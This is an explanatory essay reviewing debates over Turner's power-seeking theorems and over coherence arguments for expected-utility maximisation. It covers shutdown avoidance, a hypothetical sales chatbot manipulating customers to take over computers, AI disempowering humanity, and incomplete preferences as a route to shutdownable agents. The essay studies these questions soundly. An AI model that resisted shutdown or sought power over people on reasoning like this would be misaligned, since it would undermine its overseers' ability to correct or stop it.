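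In a July 2021 note, Turner told readers of the post that the theorems no longer needed the IID assumption. This change extended the earlier theorems rather than correcting them, since they are still true for IID rewards and are nearly a special case of the new ones. When all states draw their rewards independently from the same distribution, swapping states leaves the overall reward distribution unchanged, so "most rearrangements" refers to only one distribution.

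The new theorems' conclusion is weaker for other distributions. If the designers will reward only candy, it doesn't follow that the agent will wait, because their choice of reward could be one of the exceptions the theorems allow. The wider debate about whether the theorems apply to trained systems includes how often real goals are exceptions.

Other changes also extended the results without correcting errors. Shah described the 2019 theorem as covering deterministic environments, where each action has only one possible outcome, whereas the later theorems allow random outcomes. The 2020 guarantee for every discount factor required the two actions to lead to completely separate states. Turner and his co-authors conjectured that the guarantee would still hold with some overlap, and the NeurIPS version allows it.

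The critics contributed to the later work. Shah and Critch are two of the NeurIPS paper's five authors, and Turner thanked Kosoy for her feedback on the rewritten post. In his review, Turner summarized the claim he had withdrawn as "optimal policies tend to seek power", without qualification, and the published paper uses the same words as its title. The wording is now easier to defend because the paper defines the tendency and states the conditions for it, but the title includes neither.

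## Power-seeking theorems: whether their assumptions fit real systems

Most critics of the 2021 theorems accept the proofs. They doubt that the theorems describe systems that people will build, or that an agent's tendency to avoid shutdown would make it a threat to humanity. Turner came to share some of these doubts.

### What counts as a separate state

The theorems compare how many futures each action leaves open, so they depend on what the modeller counts as a separate state. Suppose a program controls a robot by pressing one of two buttons at each step. At the first step, button A leaves the robot on and button B switches it off for good. At the second step, if the robot is still on, A sends it into the left room and B sends it into the right room. If the robot is off, the program can still press either button, but nothing happens.

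There are three end states: left, right and off. Suppose their rewards are independent and uniform, and the program is scored only on where the robot ends up. Leaving the robot on leads to a POWER of 2/3, and switching it off leads to 1/2. Leaving it on is optimal with probability 2/3.

Suppose a log now records every button press. The robot can end up off with a log that reads either BA or BB, so there are four end states, two for each first move. If each end state has its own independent reward, both first moves lead to a POWER of 2/3, and each is optimal half the time. The tendency to avoid shutdown has disappeared, even though the robot behaves exactly as before.

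A LessWrong commenter called ofer raised this objection in a general form. With a complete log, no two sequences of actions ever lead to the same state, so any MDP with a fixed number of actions becomes a tree that branches equally everywhere. When rewards are IID, the future looks the same from every point in such a tree, so all states have equal POWER. It seemed absurd to ofer that a log with no effect on anything could abolish instrumental convergence, so he concluded that POWER with IID rewards was the wrong way to define instrumental convergence. He also thought real environments might already contain such logs, because in a sufficiently complex physical world the positions of all the atoms may record everything the agent has done.

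Turner accepted the calculation but not the conclusion. The log gives reward functions more to depend on. Reward functions for the original robot ignore the log, so they always give the two "off" states, BA and BB, the same reward. Under those functions, leaving the robot on is still optimal with probability 2/3. The tendency disappears only if every possible log gets its own randomly drawn reward, which adds functions that reward the program for pressing B twice. Turner agreed that most reward functions of this kind favour no particular action, but he didn't see that as a problem. He also pointed out that the imagined log keeps recording the agent's choices after the agent has been destroyed, which a real security camera could not do.

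His other reply was that modellers can't choose the states freely. An agent's designers decide what information it receives and what actions it can take, the environment determines what happens next, and together these fix the MDP. If Pac-Man's game-over screen came in five googolplex variants, most optimal players would want to die immediately, but the agent does not in fact receive such inputs. Another commenter objected that this only moves the subjective choice to the design of the agent. If a designer described Pac-Man coarsely enough, dying and surviving might each lead to a single state. Turner answered that he was making predictions about the agents people will build, and that their design is an empirical question. He found it plausible that the choice of encoding would make little difference in practice, but did not claim to have shown this.

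Turner and ofer did not settle the case of a sales chatbot. In ofer's version, the environment is as detailed as the Earth, the chatbot's messages appear in it whatever else happens, and the reward is the money a customer pays. He argued that an optimal policy might write a message that manipulates the customer into starting a process that takes over most of the world's computers, to secure the payments. Turner replied that this environment has no instrumental convergence, because nothing that happens in it can stop the chatbot from writing or limit what it writes, so most reward functions give it no reason to prefer one text to another. But ofer thought "most" was the wrong test, because nobody will pick a reward function at random from all possible ones. He wanted to weight reward functions by how likely designers are to use them, with simple ones counting for more. Turner said that one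 can calculate POWER with such weights, but he didn't find it obvious that they would have the effect ofer expected.

This disagreement also affects the published theorems. When Turner and colleagues say a result holds for most rearrangements of the rewards, they count every rearrangement equally. They acknowledge in a footnote that some may be more likely than others in practice.

For part of the exchange, ofer was discussing the arXiv version, which he had read carefully, while Turner was defending a much broader draft that he had not yet posted. Turner apologised for not making this clear. ofer also gave a counterexample to the arXiv version's claim that actions that allow strictly more control over the future are always robustly instrumental. In his example, the agent starts at a junction where it can wait forever. Waiting keeps every option open, but most reward functions make it optimal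 to move on. Turner agreed that he had worded the claim poorly and said the new version was more careful.

Thorstad (2026) makes a similar point about shutdown with a thought experiment in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. It replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent might count sheep. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave. If 98 such states replace "off" in the version of the robot example without the log, and all rewards are independent, a farsighted program will send the robot to Dreamland 98% of the time.

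Thorstad, a philosopher, argues that defenders of the theorems face a dilemma. If they accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, then designers can remove the danger by building a Dreamland. If they reply that a sophisticated agent would see that all the sheep are much the same, they give up counting states, their reason for expecting agents to avoid shutdown.

Turner's remark about Pac-Man implies the first answer, since he agreed that optimal players would tend to die if they could distinguish that many game-over states and receive different rewards for them. But this wouldn't make Dreamland a practical safety measure, because it would attract an agent only if the agent cared which sheep it was counting. If all sheep are worth the same to the agent, Dreamland is effectively a single option. The same applies to the thousands of ways to stay alive in Pac-Man. Extra states count only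 as far as the agent's goals distinguish between them, and the theorems don't establish what goals a real agent will have.

### Optimal policies and trained agents

Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher, told Turner early on that it was misguided to think about optimal policies at all. He suggested that the optimal policy for human reproduction would probably involve being born with an enormous amount of knowledge, and that knowing this doesn't help predict what people do. In any environment like the real world, the optimal policy would be impossibly complex and require infinite computing power. Conversely, Ngo knew almost nothing about optimal play in the video game StarCraft, but he could still confidently say that AlphaStar, an AI system that plays it, would not take over the world.

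Turner defended optimal policies as a simplified problem that researchers should solve first. Ngo replied that some simplifications mislead researchers. An optimal policy in a small MDP is like a cheat sheet that lists the right answer for every situation. He thought this differed from skill, although the two look alike in very simple cases.

Turner's best argument for his approach did not require the agent to be optimal. He argued that if most goals are easier to achieve when the agent is running, and people can see this, then a more intelligent agent can see it too. He compared this to playing Garry Kasparov at chess. Turner could not predict Kasparov's opening, but he could predict that Kasparov would not let himself be checkmated in two moves. This argument has some force for an agent that has goals and plans to achieve them. Ngo doubted that training on a reward would reliably produce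 such an agent, or that its goals would match the reward. Neural networks might, for instance, learn to follow rules much more readily than to plan.

Turner later added a comment to this exchange saying that Ngo had been very right. He called his failure to listen a serious error that had made his work much less impactful. In May 2023 he added a note to one of his forum posts about the theorems, describing the post as correct in its narrow technical claims but practically irrelevant to alignment.

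His reason was that he had misunderstood what a reward does during training. The theorems treat a reward function as the agent's goal, but in many common training methods the reward only determines how strongly each experience changes the agent.

Take the delivery robot that can choose between an icy short lane, with an expected reward of 8, and a long road, with a reward of 7. Suppose the robot stores a single number, θ, and takes the long road with probability 1/(1 + e^−θ). It starts with θ = 0 and so takes each route half the time. After each trip by the long road, a simple training rule increases θ by

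learning rate × reward × (1 − probability of the long road).

If the learning rate is 1 and the robot happens to take the long road first, θ rises by 1 × 7 × 0.5 = 3.5. The probability of taking the long road again is then 97%. The optimal policy is still to take the short lane, but the robot will now rarely try it and may take a long time to learn that it is better.

A reward of 70 with a learning rate of 0.1 would have changed the robot by the same amount. In this rule, the reward multiplies one update. The robot has learned a habit of taking the long road, and nothing inside it represents reward or tries to get more of it.

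A larger network may learn to represent goals and plan for them, but these goals need not match the reward. Thorstad describes an agent trained to open chests with keys. It came to value the keys themselves, and when keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. Such an agent can be skilful but far from optimal for the reward its designers chose.

Turner and colleagues warned in their conclusion that "learned policies are rarely optimal" and that their results do not mathematically prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. This warning is about how well an agent performs and doesn't address what it is trying to do. Elsewhere they wrote that they expected the main conclusions to generalise beyond optimal policies, since researchers are always trying to bring trained policies closer to the optimum. Turner has since said that the paper very strongly makes the mistake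 of assuming that an agent necessarily pursues reward. He says he has added disclaimers about this and considers the new version passable in this respect.

An appendix to the paper already showed that limited skill can reverse a comparison of POWER. An agent chooses between two states, each with an astronomically large number of actions. In the first, half the actions lead to one end state and half to another. In the second, one action leads to one end state, another leads to a second, and all the others lead to a third. If rewards are uniformly distributed, an optimal and farsighted agent has a POWER of 2/3 in the first state and 3/4 in the second. But an agent that learns by trial and error will almost certainly never find the two rare actions. From the second state, it can then reach only one outcome, worth 1/2 on average, so it has more control in the first.

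In the comment conceding Ngo's point, Turner said that the theorems are still interesting for agents that plan using an internal utility function. On this reading, the theorems apply if training produces such an agent, but they don't show whether it will.

### Dropping the assumption of optimality

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli tried to remove the assumption that agents follow optimal policies. They noticed that the symmetry argument requires only that a decision-making procedure be retargetable, meaning that changing some parameter, such as the utilities of the outcomes, can shift its choices from one set of outcomes to another.

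The waiting game, in which only waiting leads to chocolate or a hug, shows how this works. Give candy, chocolate and the hug utilities of 2, 1 and 0, which can be arranged in six ways, and compare five agents:

| How the agent chooses an outcome | Arrangements that favour candy | Arrangements that favour waiting | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest utility | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Lowest utility | 2 | 4 | 0 |
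| At random, with probability proportional to e^utility | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| At random from those with a utility of at least 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Always candy | 6 | 0 | 0 |

Only the first agent is optimal. The second does as badly as possible, but it still waits in most arrangements because two of the three outcomes require waiting. The third, a Boltzmann-rational agent, often makes mistakes. The fourth is a satisficer, which accepts anything good enough. The theorem doesn't apply to the last agent, which isn't retargetable because changing the utilities has no effect on it.

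*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* also strengthens a result about optimal policies. In a small environment with two rooms and a shutdown state, the 2021 theorems guaranteed that avoiding shutdown maximises average reward for at least half of the rearrangements of any reward function. The later paper raises this bound to three quarters. The shutdown state can exchange rewards with three other states in which the agent can stay, so each arrangement that favours shutdown corresponds to three that don't. In Pac-Man, which has many more such states, perhaps only one reward function in a million makes it optimal to die immediately.

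The theorem covers several kinds of imperfect decision-makers and doesn't require the agent to see the whole environment. For agents trained by reinforcement learning, however, it still needs assumptions about how training responds to the reward. The paper discusses the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player explores a series of rooms. If an agent explores so poorly during training that it never leaves the first room, rewards in the other rooms can't redirect its training towards them, and the theorem gives no reason to expect the agent to go there. Researchers therefore have to check whether training is retargetable for each system. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner's dissertation, introduces this work more confidently, as a translation of the theory to "learned, real-world policies".

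Like the 2021 theorems, the later results require outcomes with the right symmetry and make claims about "most" cases, which now means most settings of the parameter, with each setting counted equally. Designers who choose settings carefully may choose only exceptions. Turner considers the later paper more relevant to realistic agents than the first, but he was reluctant to publicise it because he thought it might reinforce misleading ideas about AI systems as utility maximisers.

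### From avoiding shutdown to disempowering humanity

The theorems matter outside mathematics mainly as support for the argument that AI systems could seize control from humans. Thorstad contends that this argument requires a much stronger claim than the one Turner and his co-authors proved. Power may help with many goals without agents being likely to pursue it, because agents can have several goals at once. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Even if many agents do pursue power, few may pursue enough of it to permanently disempower humanity. The argument for existential risk requires that agents pursue power to this extent, which Thorstad calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

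The theorems' results about shutdown come closest to showing that an AI system would try to take over. But resistance to shutdown matters mostly later in the argument, as an answer to people who say that humans could simply switch off a system that was trying to take over. It does not establish that a system would try. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents with a discount factor close to 1 would accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they say they do not yet formally understand when POWER-seeking disempowers other agents.

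The theorems' definition of power makes it harder to infer that an agent seeking power would take it from people. POWER measures how well an agent can achieve its goals on average, and in Thorstad's view an agent could seek it in order to help humanity, save the whales or drink green tea. The definition doesn't mention control over people. In an MDP, other people appear only as part of the environment, so an agent can gain POWER without anyone else losing it.

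Thorstad cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who also finds that superintelligent agents may tend to preserve their options. Gallow argues, however, that disempowering humanity could reduce those options, for example by leaving the agent with fewer others to interact with. He also distinguishes a bias towards keeping options open from a bias towards making them as secure as possible. An agent with the first bias may avoid closing off its options without taking steps to protect them. Both points weaken a reply that a defender might make, that such an agent has a reason to disempower humans because they can take its options away. More generally, Gallow argues that weak assumptions about what an agent wants support few conclusions about what it will pursue, so predicting dangerous power-seeking requires assuming more about the agent's nature and motives.

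Thorstad's most general objection is that how an agent would behave if its values were rearranged doesn't affect what it does with the values it has. He imagines an agent in the environment with two rooms. It assigns a value of 3 to shutdown, 2 to each of two states in the left room, 1 to each of two states in the right room, and 0 to the other three states. There are 1,680 ways to arrange these values among the eight states, and for a farsighted agent, shutdown is the single best outcome in only 321 of them, or about 19%. But this agent has the original arrangement, so it shuts itself down.

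The rearrangements would matter if the agent could easily have ended up with one of them, and Thorstad doubts that it could. He compares the agent to a person who meets an old lady and can help, rob, blackmail or murder her. If the four outcomes have different values, a crime has the highest value in 18 of the 24 possible arrangements. But because upbringing and training do not assign values to outcomes at random, it does not follow that a decent person was lucky to turn out decent, or that the danger grows whenever someone thinks of another crime.

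Turner and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They wrote that, under their conditions, one should expect an arbitrary reward function to encourage power-seeking if one knows nothing else about it, but that designers usually try to choose a good one. They added that it may still be hard to specify a reward function that does not encourage harmful power-seeking. The theorems don't measure this difficulty. If designers choosing blindly would succeed one time in five, designers choosing carefully could succeed much more often, and the proofs give no way to estimate how often.

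The theorems are a stronger answer to the sceptics Turner originally had in mind, who thought a machine would seek power only if someone gave it human-like instincts. In the models he studied, the tendency comes from the structure of the environment, and an agent with no fear of death may avoid shutdown because shutdown would stop it from doing something else. Anyone who accepts this and still expects AI systems to be safe has to explain why training will produce systems that don't seek power.

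Thorstad's explanation is that capable systems will learn enough about morality to avoid catastrophic goals. He asked GPT-4o, which he describes as far from the best language model, to suppose that its only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he suggested giving everyone tumours to speed up research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is weak evidence because the model was describing what it would do in a hypothetical situation, and a system can understand a moral rule without being motivated by it. Thorstad, like the theorems' defenders, has to assume something about what training instils.

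## Coherence arguments: a dispute over what the theorems prove

The power-seeking theorems describe agents that maximise a reward or utility function, and critics doubted that training produces such agents. Coherence arguments give a reason to expect that advanced AI systems will nevertheless look like expected utility maximisers. The first premise is that agents that cannot be represented as maximising expected utility are liable to pursue dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy would leave the agent better off in some respect it cares about and worse off in none. The second premise is that sufficiently advanced AI systems will not pursue dominated strategies.

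The first premise is supposed to be one or more theorems. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to write about AI alignment, described "a large family of coherence theorems" in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*. He wrote that if an agent's behaviour doesn't fit the pattern of expected utility, "you must be visibly shooting yourself in the foot".

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley checked the cited theorems and found that none supports the premise. He traced the mistake to a 2007 paper by Steve Omohundro, which offered a version of the standard theorem about expected utility "derived from a lack of vulnerabilities rather than from given axioms".

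### What the cited theorems assume

| Theorem | Assumption | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern | Preferences between lotteries with known probabilities satisfy four axioms | The agent can be represented as maximising expected utility; an agent that breaks any of the axioms cannot |
| Savage | Preferences satisfy a similar set of axioms, with no probabilities given | The same, with probabilities derived from the agent's preferences |
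| Dutch book | The agent bets according to its degrees of belief | If those beliefs break the rules of probability, a bookmaker can sell it bets that guarantee a loss |
| Complete class | The agent's preferences are complete and transitive | A policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some probabilities, all above zero |

The four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms are completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. Completeness means that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. Transitivity means that if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z. Independence means that an agent that prefers X to Y still does when both are mixed with the same chance of some third option. Continuity rules out options so good or so bad that even the smallest chance of them would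 outweigh any ordinary preference. Dominated strategies do not appear in the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem or in Savage's.

Dutch-book arguments do involve guaranteed losses. Someone who thinks rain is 60% likely and dry weather is also 60% likely will pay 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it rains, and 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it doesn't. The two tickets cost £1.20 and together pay exactly £1. But the loss comes from the person's inconsistent beliefs, and the argument puts no limits on what the person may want.

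The complete class theorem comes closest to proving the claim. Suppose a walker can take an umbrella (scoring 8 in rain and 6 in dry weather), a heavy coat (7 and 5) or nothing (2 and 10). The umbrella beats the coat in both kinds of weather, so the coat is dominated. The umbrella is best if the chance of rain is above 40%, and nothing is best if it is below. Each undominated choice therefore maximises the expected score for some probability of rain. But the scores already rank every result against every other, so the theorem assumes complete preferences and cannot show that an agent needs them.

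Thornley also found gaps in Omohundro's derivation. Omohundro overlooked completeness, so he treated preferences without cycles as if they ranked all options against each other. For choices involving chance, he relied on an earlier argument by the economist Jerry Green, who had assumed every axiom except independence.

Omohundro's derivation has a proof gap, and later authors took true theorems to prove more than they do. Whether the premise is false depends on whether an agent with incomplete preferences can avoid dominated strategies.

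### The money pump and the rule that avoids it

Thornley argues that an agent can have incomplete preferences even though it has to choose something. An agent can lack a preference between two options because it is indifferent or because it has a preferential gap, and completeness rules out only the gap. Adding a small bonus to one option distinguishes the two cases. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will take whichever pot gets an eleventh. Someone with a preferential gap between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still prefer neither after a dollar is added to the egg.

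A money pump is a series of trades that leaves an agent worse off by its own standards. Thornley takes one for preferential gaps from the philosophers Ruth Chang and Johan Gustafsson. Let A be the egg with a dollar, A− the egg alone and B the album. The agent prefers A to A− but has a gap between B and each of them. It starts with A and knows that two offers are coming:

1. It can swap A for B. It doesn't prefer A to B, so it may accept.
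2. If it has B, it can swap B for A−. It doesn't prefer B to A−, so it may accept again.

An agent that accepts both offers loses a dollar for nothing, but its preferences don't require it to accept either one. By contrast, an agent with cyclic preferences, which prefers the egg to the album, the album to a painting and the painting to the egg, would want every trade and would pay a little each time round.

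Thornley's remedy is a rule that an agent should never choose an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. An agent that follows this rule can swap A for B, but will then refuse A−, because it likes A− less than A, which it gave up. It ends up with B, the album, which is no worse than what it started with.

He also gives a short proof that the rule never makes the agent act against its preferences, provided its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the offers and its own later choices. Suppose the agent has turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z. The rule forbids Y because the agent prefers X to Y. This conflicts with the agent's preferences only if it prefers Y to Z. By transitivity, it would then also prefer X to Z, so both options would be worse than X. An agent that foresaw this would have kept X.

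### Whether the critics misread the claim

Rohin Shah, one of the critics who narrowed Turner's power-seeking result, thought Thornley's title was wrong. He answered in the comments with a small theorem about an agent that puts a price on every swap. If the agent would pay $1 to exchange tea for coffee, pay $1 to exchange coffee for juice, and exchange juice for tea for free, anyone can take $2 from it each time it completes the cycle. Shah's theorem is that an agent nobody can exploit in this way has no such cycles. He called it a coherence theorem and said that an English summary of a theorem can't be expected to list every assumption.

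Thornley agreed that this was a theorem, but it rules out only cycles and does not show that the agent maximises expected utility. It also assumes completeness, as Shah himself pointed out, because the agent has a price for every swap. Shah accepted that there are no coherence theorems in Thornley's sense, though he found that definition odd. They agreed on the mathematics but still disagreed about whether earlier authors had made a serious error.

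Another commenter called the title "just straightforwardly wrong" and wanted a better argument against completeness. But the original argument is meant to predict how advanced AI systems will behave, so its defenders need a reason to expect those systems to have complete preferences, and Thornley only needs to show that the reason they gave fails.

The charge of misreading is justified for only some of Yudkowsky's statements. His description of coherence theorems as a loose family, in which avoiding one kind of self-defeating behaviour gives an agent one kind of consistency, fits both the Dutch-book and complete class theorems. His remark about shooting yourself in the foot is a stronger claim because it covers every agent that doesn't fit expected utility, and no cited theorem supports it without assuming completeness.

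Shah also said that he had made the same conceptual point years earlier. His better-known objection, from 2018, is that a utility function can describe any behaviour. An "agent" that does nothing maximises a utility function that values doing nothing most. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) uses this example to show how little coherence reveals by itself. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, disagreed with Shah about what follows for advanced AI.

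Shah's objection is compatible with Thornley's because the two concern utility functions over different outcomes. Shah's point is that a utility function over complete histories of what the agent did can fit any behavior. Thornley's is about utility functions over things in the world, such as eggs and albums. No such function fits an agent that prefers the egg with the dollar to the egg alone but has no preference between the album and either of them. Predicting that an AI system will gather resources or resist shutdown requires a utility function over things in the world.

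The lag is at least fifteen years from Omohundro's paper to Thornley's post of 20 February 2023, or about eleven if Shah's 2018 criticism counts. Thornley thought nobody had yet pointed out that the premise was false, but John Wentworth had published the right kind of counterexample in 2019, although it used the wrong decision rule.

### Wentworth's markets and Soares's objection

Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* (2019) describes someone who prefers both pepperoni pizza and mushroom pizza to plain cheese but will never swap pepperoni for mushroom or mushroom for pepperoni. Wentworth modelled this person as a committee of two, one wanting pepperoni and the other mushrooms, who must agree unanimously to any change. The committee never pays to end up back where it started, so he concluded that nobody can exploit it, although no utility function describes its choices. He thought that a committee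 that requires unanimity could represent any consistent but incomplete preferences over a finite set of options.

Wentworth's main example was a market. Traders accept a deal only if it leaves none of them worse off, and the market's response to an offer depends on which traders hold the wealth, so two markets with the same prices can respond differently to the same offer. He suggested that committees would often be a better model than single agents, including for humans.

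Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky also works, disputed this the morning after a public debate between Wentworth and Yudkowsky. Soares's *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* reconstructs the conversation. In it, Wentworth considers a market made up of Alice and Bob, which receives two offers:

| Offer | Alice | Bob | Who refuses |
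|---|---|---|---|
| First | loses 1 pepper | gains 2 mushrooms | Alice |
| Second | gains 3 peppers | loses 2 mushrooms | Bob |
| Both together | gains 2 peppers | no change | |

Wentworth took the two refusals to show that a market is not an agent, because it passes up a certain gain. Soares replied that competent traders would accept both offers, and Alice would then give Bob a pepper, leaving each of them one pepper better off. If the rules forbade side payments, they could still agree in advance to accept offers that one of them would otherwise refuse. Suppose a coin toss decides whether Alice gains $1,000,000 and Bob loses $1, or the other way round. Each would refuse the result in which they lose $1, but if both promise to accept either result, each expects to gain about $500,000.

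The dialogue also contains a numerical error in an earlier example, which is meant to show that a market's choices depend on who is rich. At the stated price of three peppers per mushroom, the utility functions imply that Alice holds six peppers for every mushroom and Bob holds one and a half. Soares reverses these ratios. With the correct ratios, neither would give up 10,000 mushrooms for the 25,000 peppers on offer, because the market price is 30,000. The example works if the offer is 60,000 peppers. Alice would accept it if she held 120,000 peppers and 20,000 mushrooms, and Bob would refuse it if he held 30,000 peppers and 20,000 mushrooms.

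Wentworth said the conversation had changed his mind somewhat, but he kept the narrower claim that committees may still describe many existing systems better than single agents do, since a pancreas and a thalamus won't arrange side payments in energy. Soares agreed that many of today's optimisers are worse at taking guaranteed gains than at avoiding money pumps.

### The reversal of June 2023

Wentworth didn't write up his change of mind for more than a year. The question became urgent when Thornley entered a contest with a proposal to use incomplete preferences to make AI systems accept shutdown. Wentworth and Lorell's *Why Not Subagents?*, published on 22 June 2023, opens with the 2019 claim and says of Soares, "Nate convinced me that it's wrong". A GreaterWrong copy of the 2019 post has no correction notice, although a list of links beneath the text includes the 2023 post.

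Their new argument is about two people who share a pizza and can each veto a change of topping. They value the toppings as follows:

| | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy |
|---|---|---|---|
| David | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| John | 2 | 3 | 1 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any move from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any move from anchovy to pepperoni, so they can't get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy. They would do better to sign a contract in which each gives up one veto.

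The contract has to suit both of them. Suppose that on 30 evenings they have mushroom and someone offers anchovy, and that on 90 evenings they have anchovy and someone offers pepperoni. Without a contract, David's total is 300 and John's is 150. If both give up their vetoes completely, David's total falls to 270. If John gives up his veto completely but David gives up his only with probability one third, they can expect anchovy on 90 evenings, the same as without a contract, and pepperoni instead of mushroom on the other 30. David's expected total is then 330 and John's is 180.

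Wentworth and Lorell concluded that incomplete preferences are unstable. Whenever an agent prefers one option to another and has a preferential gap between each of them and a third, it can gain by committing in advance to more complete preferences. They summed this up as "non-dominated strategy implies utility maximization". They also said that the argument was not rigorous and listed several weaknesses, such as its assumption that David and John expect the same offers.

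In his February post, Thornley had already described the main fault in the 2019 post. An agent that always keeps what it has will sometimes miss a guaranteed gain. If it can swap the egg for the album and then the album for the egg plus a dollar, it refuses the first swap and never gets the dollar. *Why Subagents?* was online by 22 August 2019, so Thornley's post came about three and a half years later. Soares had raised his objection earlier, but his dialogue appeared about a month after Thornley's post.

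### Whether agents would complete their preferences

Thornley replied to Wentworth and Lorell in the comments that their argument covers only agents that veto trades without looking ahead. He proposed a broader rule called Caprice. An agent can be described by several utility functions, and it prefers one result to another only if at least one function ranks the first result higher and none ranks it lower. Caprice forbids any sequence of trades if another available sequence leads to a result the agent prefers, and lets the agent choose arbitrarily among the rest.

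In the pizza case, an agent that has mushroom and foresees that it could later swap anchovy for pepperoni will at least trade mushroom for anchovy. It may then stop at anchovy, which it can't compare with either of the others, but it will not end up with mushroom when it could have had pepperoni. The contract would therefore improve nothing, and the agent has no need to change its preferences. An agent that doesn't foresee the second offer may miss the gain, but it doesn't know what it missed, so it has no reason to change itself. A designer who foresees more than the agent might still give it complete preferences, but coherence arguments were supposed to show that capable agents would develop them by themselves.

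Wentworth objected that an agent that plans ahead may still not know which trades it will be able to make. When David and John get an offer of anchovy, they don't know whether an offer of pepperoni will follow. Wentworth considered small decision trees with known branches a poor model of the world.

Thornley answered that the agent can treat the first trade as a gamble. If the second offer has a 50% chance of arriving, swapping the egg for the album could leave the agent with either the egg and a dollar or just the album. The agent may have no preference between that gamble and the egg, in which case keeping the egg is not a dominated strategy.

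One commenter didn't accept this. However the uncertainty resolves, the gamble gives the agent something either better than the egg or incomparable with it, so he thought the agent should always take it. Thornley showed that this principle leads to a cycle. Under it, an agent that has a gap between egg and album would have to prefer:

- the album to a coin toss between the album minus a dollar and the egg plus a dollar;
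- that coin toss to the egg;
- the egg to a coin toss between the egg minus a dollar and the album plus a dollar;
- that second coin toss to the album.

In each comparison, the preferred option gives a better outcome on one side of the coin, and on the other side the agent can't compare the two outcomes. The commenter's principle can't be a requirement of coherence, because it leads to cyclic preferences, which are the most vulnerable to money pumps.

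Other commenters questioned whether the parties would agree to the contracts. Traders with private information can't always reach an efficient deal, and some choices can't be reversed. If a boat can rescue only one of two people from an island, neither will agree to stay behind in exchange for better odds later.

### Separate arguments for completeness

A defender can set the contracts aside and argue that a rational agent should have complete preferences anyway. Gustafsson's 2022 book gives money-pump arguments for all four axioms, starting with completeness. His arguments for the other three assume completeness, so if Thornley's rule defeats the first argument, the others no longer apply to agents with incomplete preferences, though they may still apply to agents with complete ones. By contrast, Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, argues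 that rationality doesn't require completeness and proposes a rule for choosing without it.

The stronger arguments involve chance. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two boxes holds the egg and which holds the album, and someone puts a dollar in the left box. Francis and Gustafsson, in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, discuss two principles that disagree here. Stochastic Dominance requires the agent to prefer the left box, because it offers the same chances of an egg or an album, with a dollar added. Statewise Maximality does not require this, because however the coin lands, the right box's contents are no worse by the agent's standards than the left's. If the agent's preferences were complete, the two principles would not conflict in this way.

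*Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proves that incomplete preferences over a rich enough set of options cannot satisfy both independence and Negative Dominance. Negative Dominance requires that someone who prefers one gamble to another also prefers at least one possible result of the first to some possible result of the second. For example, a coin toss might give a person three apples and take away one orange, or give them three oranges and take away one apple. They may be unable to compare either result with what they already have. But the toss gains them one apple and one orange on average, so they will accept it if they apply several utility functions to expected amounts. They then violate Negative Dominance, because they prefer the toss to what they have without preferring either of its results.

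Soares's coin toss for $1,000,000 has the same structure. As a committee, Alice and Bob prefer neither result to no deal, yet they both sign. This weakens the case that signing completes their preferences, because a committee with incomplete preferences can want the gamble as a whole. Keeping preferences incomplete, however, means giving up either independence or Negative Dominance. That is a reason for a philosopher to favour completeness, but it isn't a guaranteed loss of the kind that coherence arguments rely on.

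### Petersen's theorems

On 30 August 2023, ten weeks after the reversal, Sami Petersen published *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, whose formal results support Thornley. Petersen requires that the agent never accept a sure loss or pass up a sure gain, even when its preferences would permit this without requiring it. He adapts Bradley's rule so that, among the plans acceptable now, the agent follows one that no other plan beat at an earlier stage. His only condition on the preferences is that no cycle contains a strict preference.

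He proves that this is enough for agents that simply re-plan at every step, provided that the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. Agents that reason backwards from the end of the decision tree don't need that condition. The adaptation matters because Bradley's original rule can fail for these agents. The results hold for decision trees of any finite size, which answers part of Wentworth's complaint about small trees.

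By Petersen's standard, an agent can therefore be undominated without maximising expected utility. The coherence premise is false as a universal claim, and so is Wentworth and Lorell's June 2023 summary. Wentworth's 2019 conclusion was right for agents that follow a better rule than the one he gave them.

Petersen also considered whether such an agent would gradually lose the gaps in its preferences as its past choices ruled out more options. He argues that this doesn't happen when the agent knows the possible decision trees, and that it can happen when unforeseen choices arise, but only up to a limit set by the number of options the agent can't compare.

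Wentworth read the proofs a couple of months later and objected in the comments that they define the problem away. As he understood the rule, the agent picks a plan at the start and then behaves as if its preferences were complete, so all the completion happens at once. He cared about what an AI system with a shutdown button would actually do. If the system had settled on a plan that kept people away from the button, the fact that another plan had once been permissible would be no comfort.

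Petersen replied that picking the album over the egg plus a dollar today doesn't reveal a preference, because the same agent might pick the egg tomorrow. He compared the agent to a mule between hay and water, which has no preference beforehand even though its destination becomes predictable once it starts walking. But he agreed that his results don't make an agent safe to shut down. Thornley's *The Shutdown Problem* (2024) proposes training agents to have incomplete preferences, but needs further conditions to make them safe to shut down.

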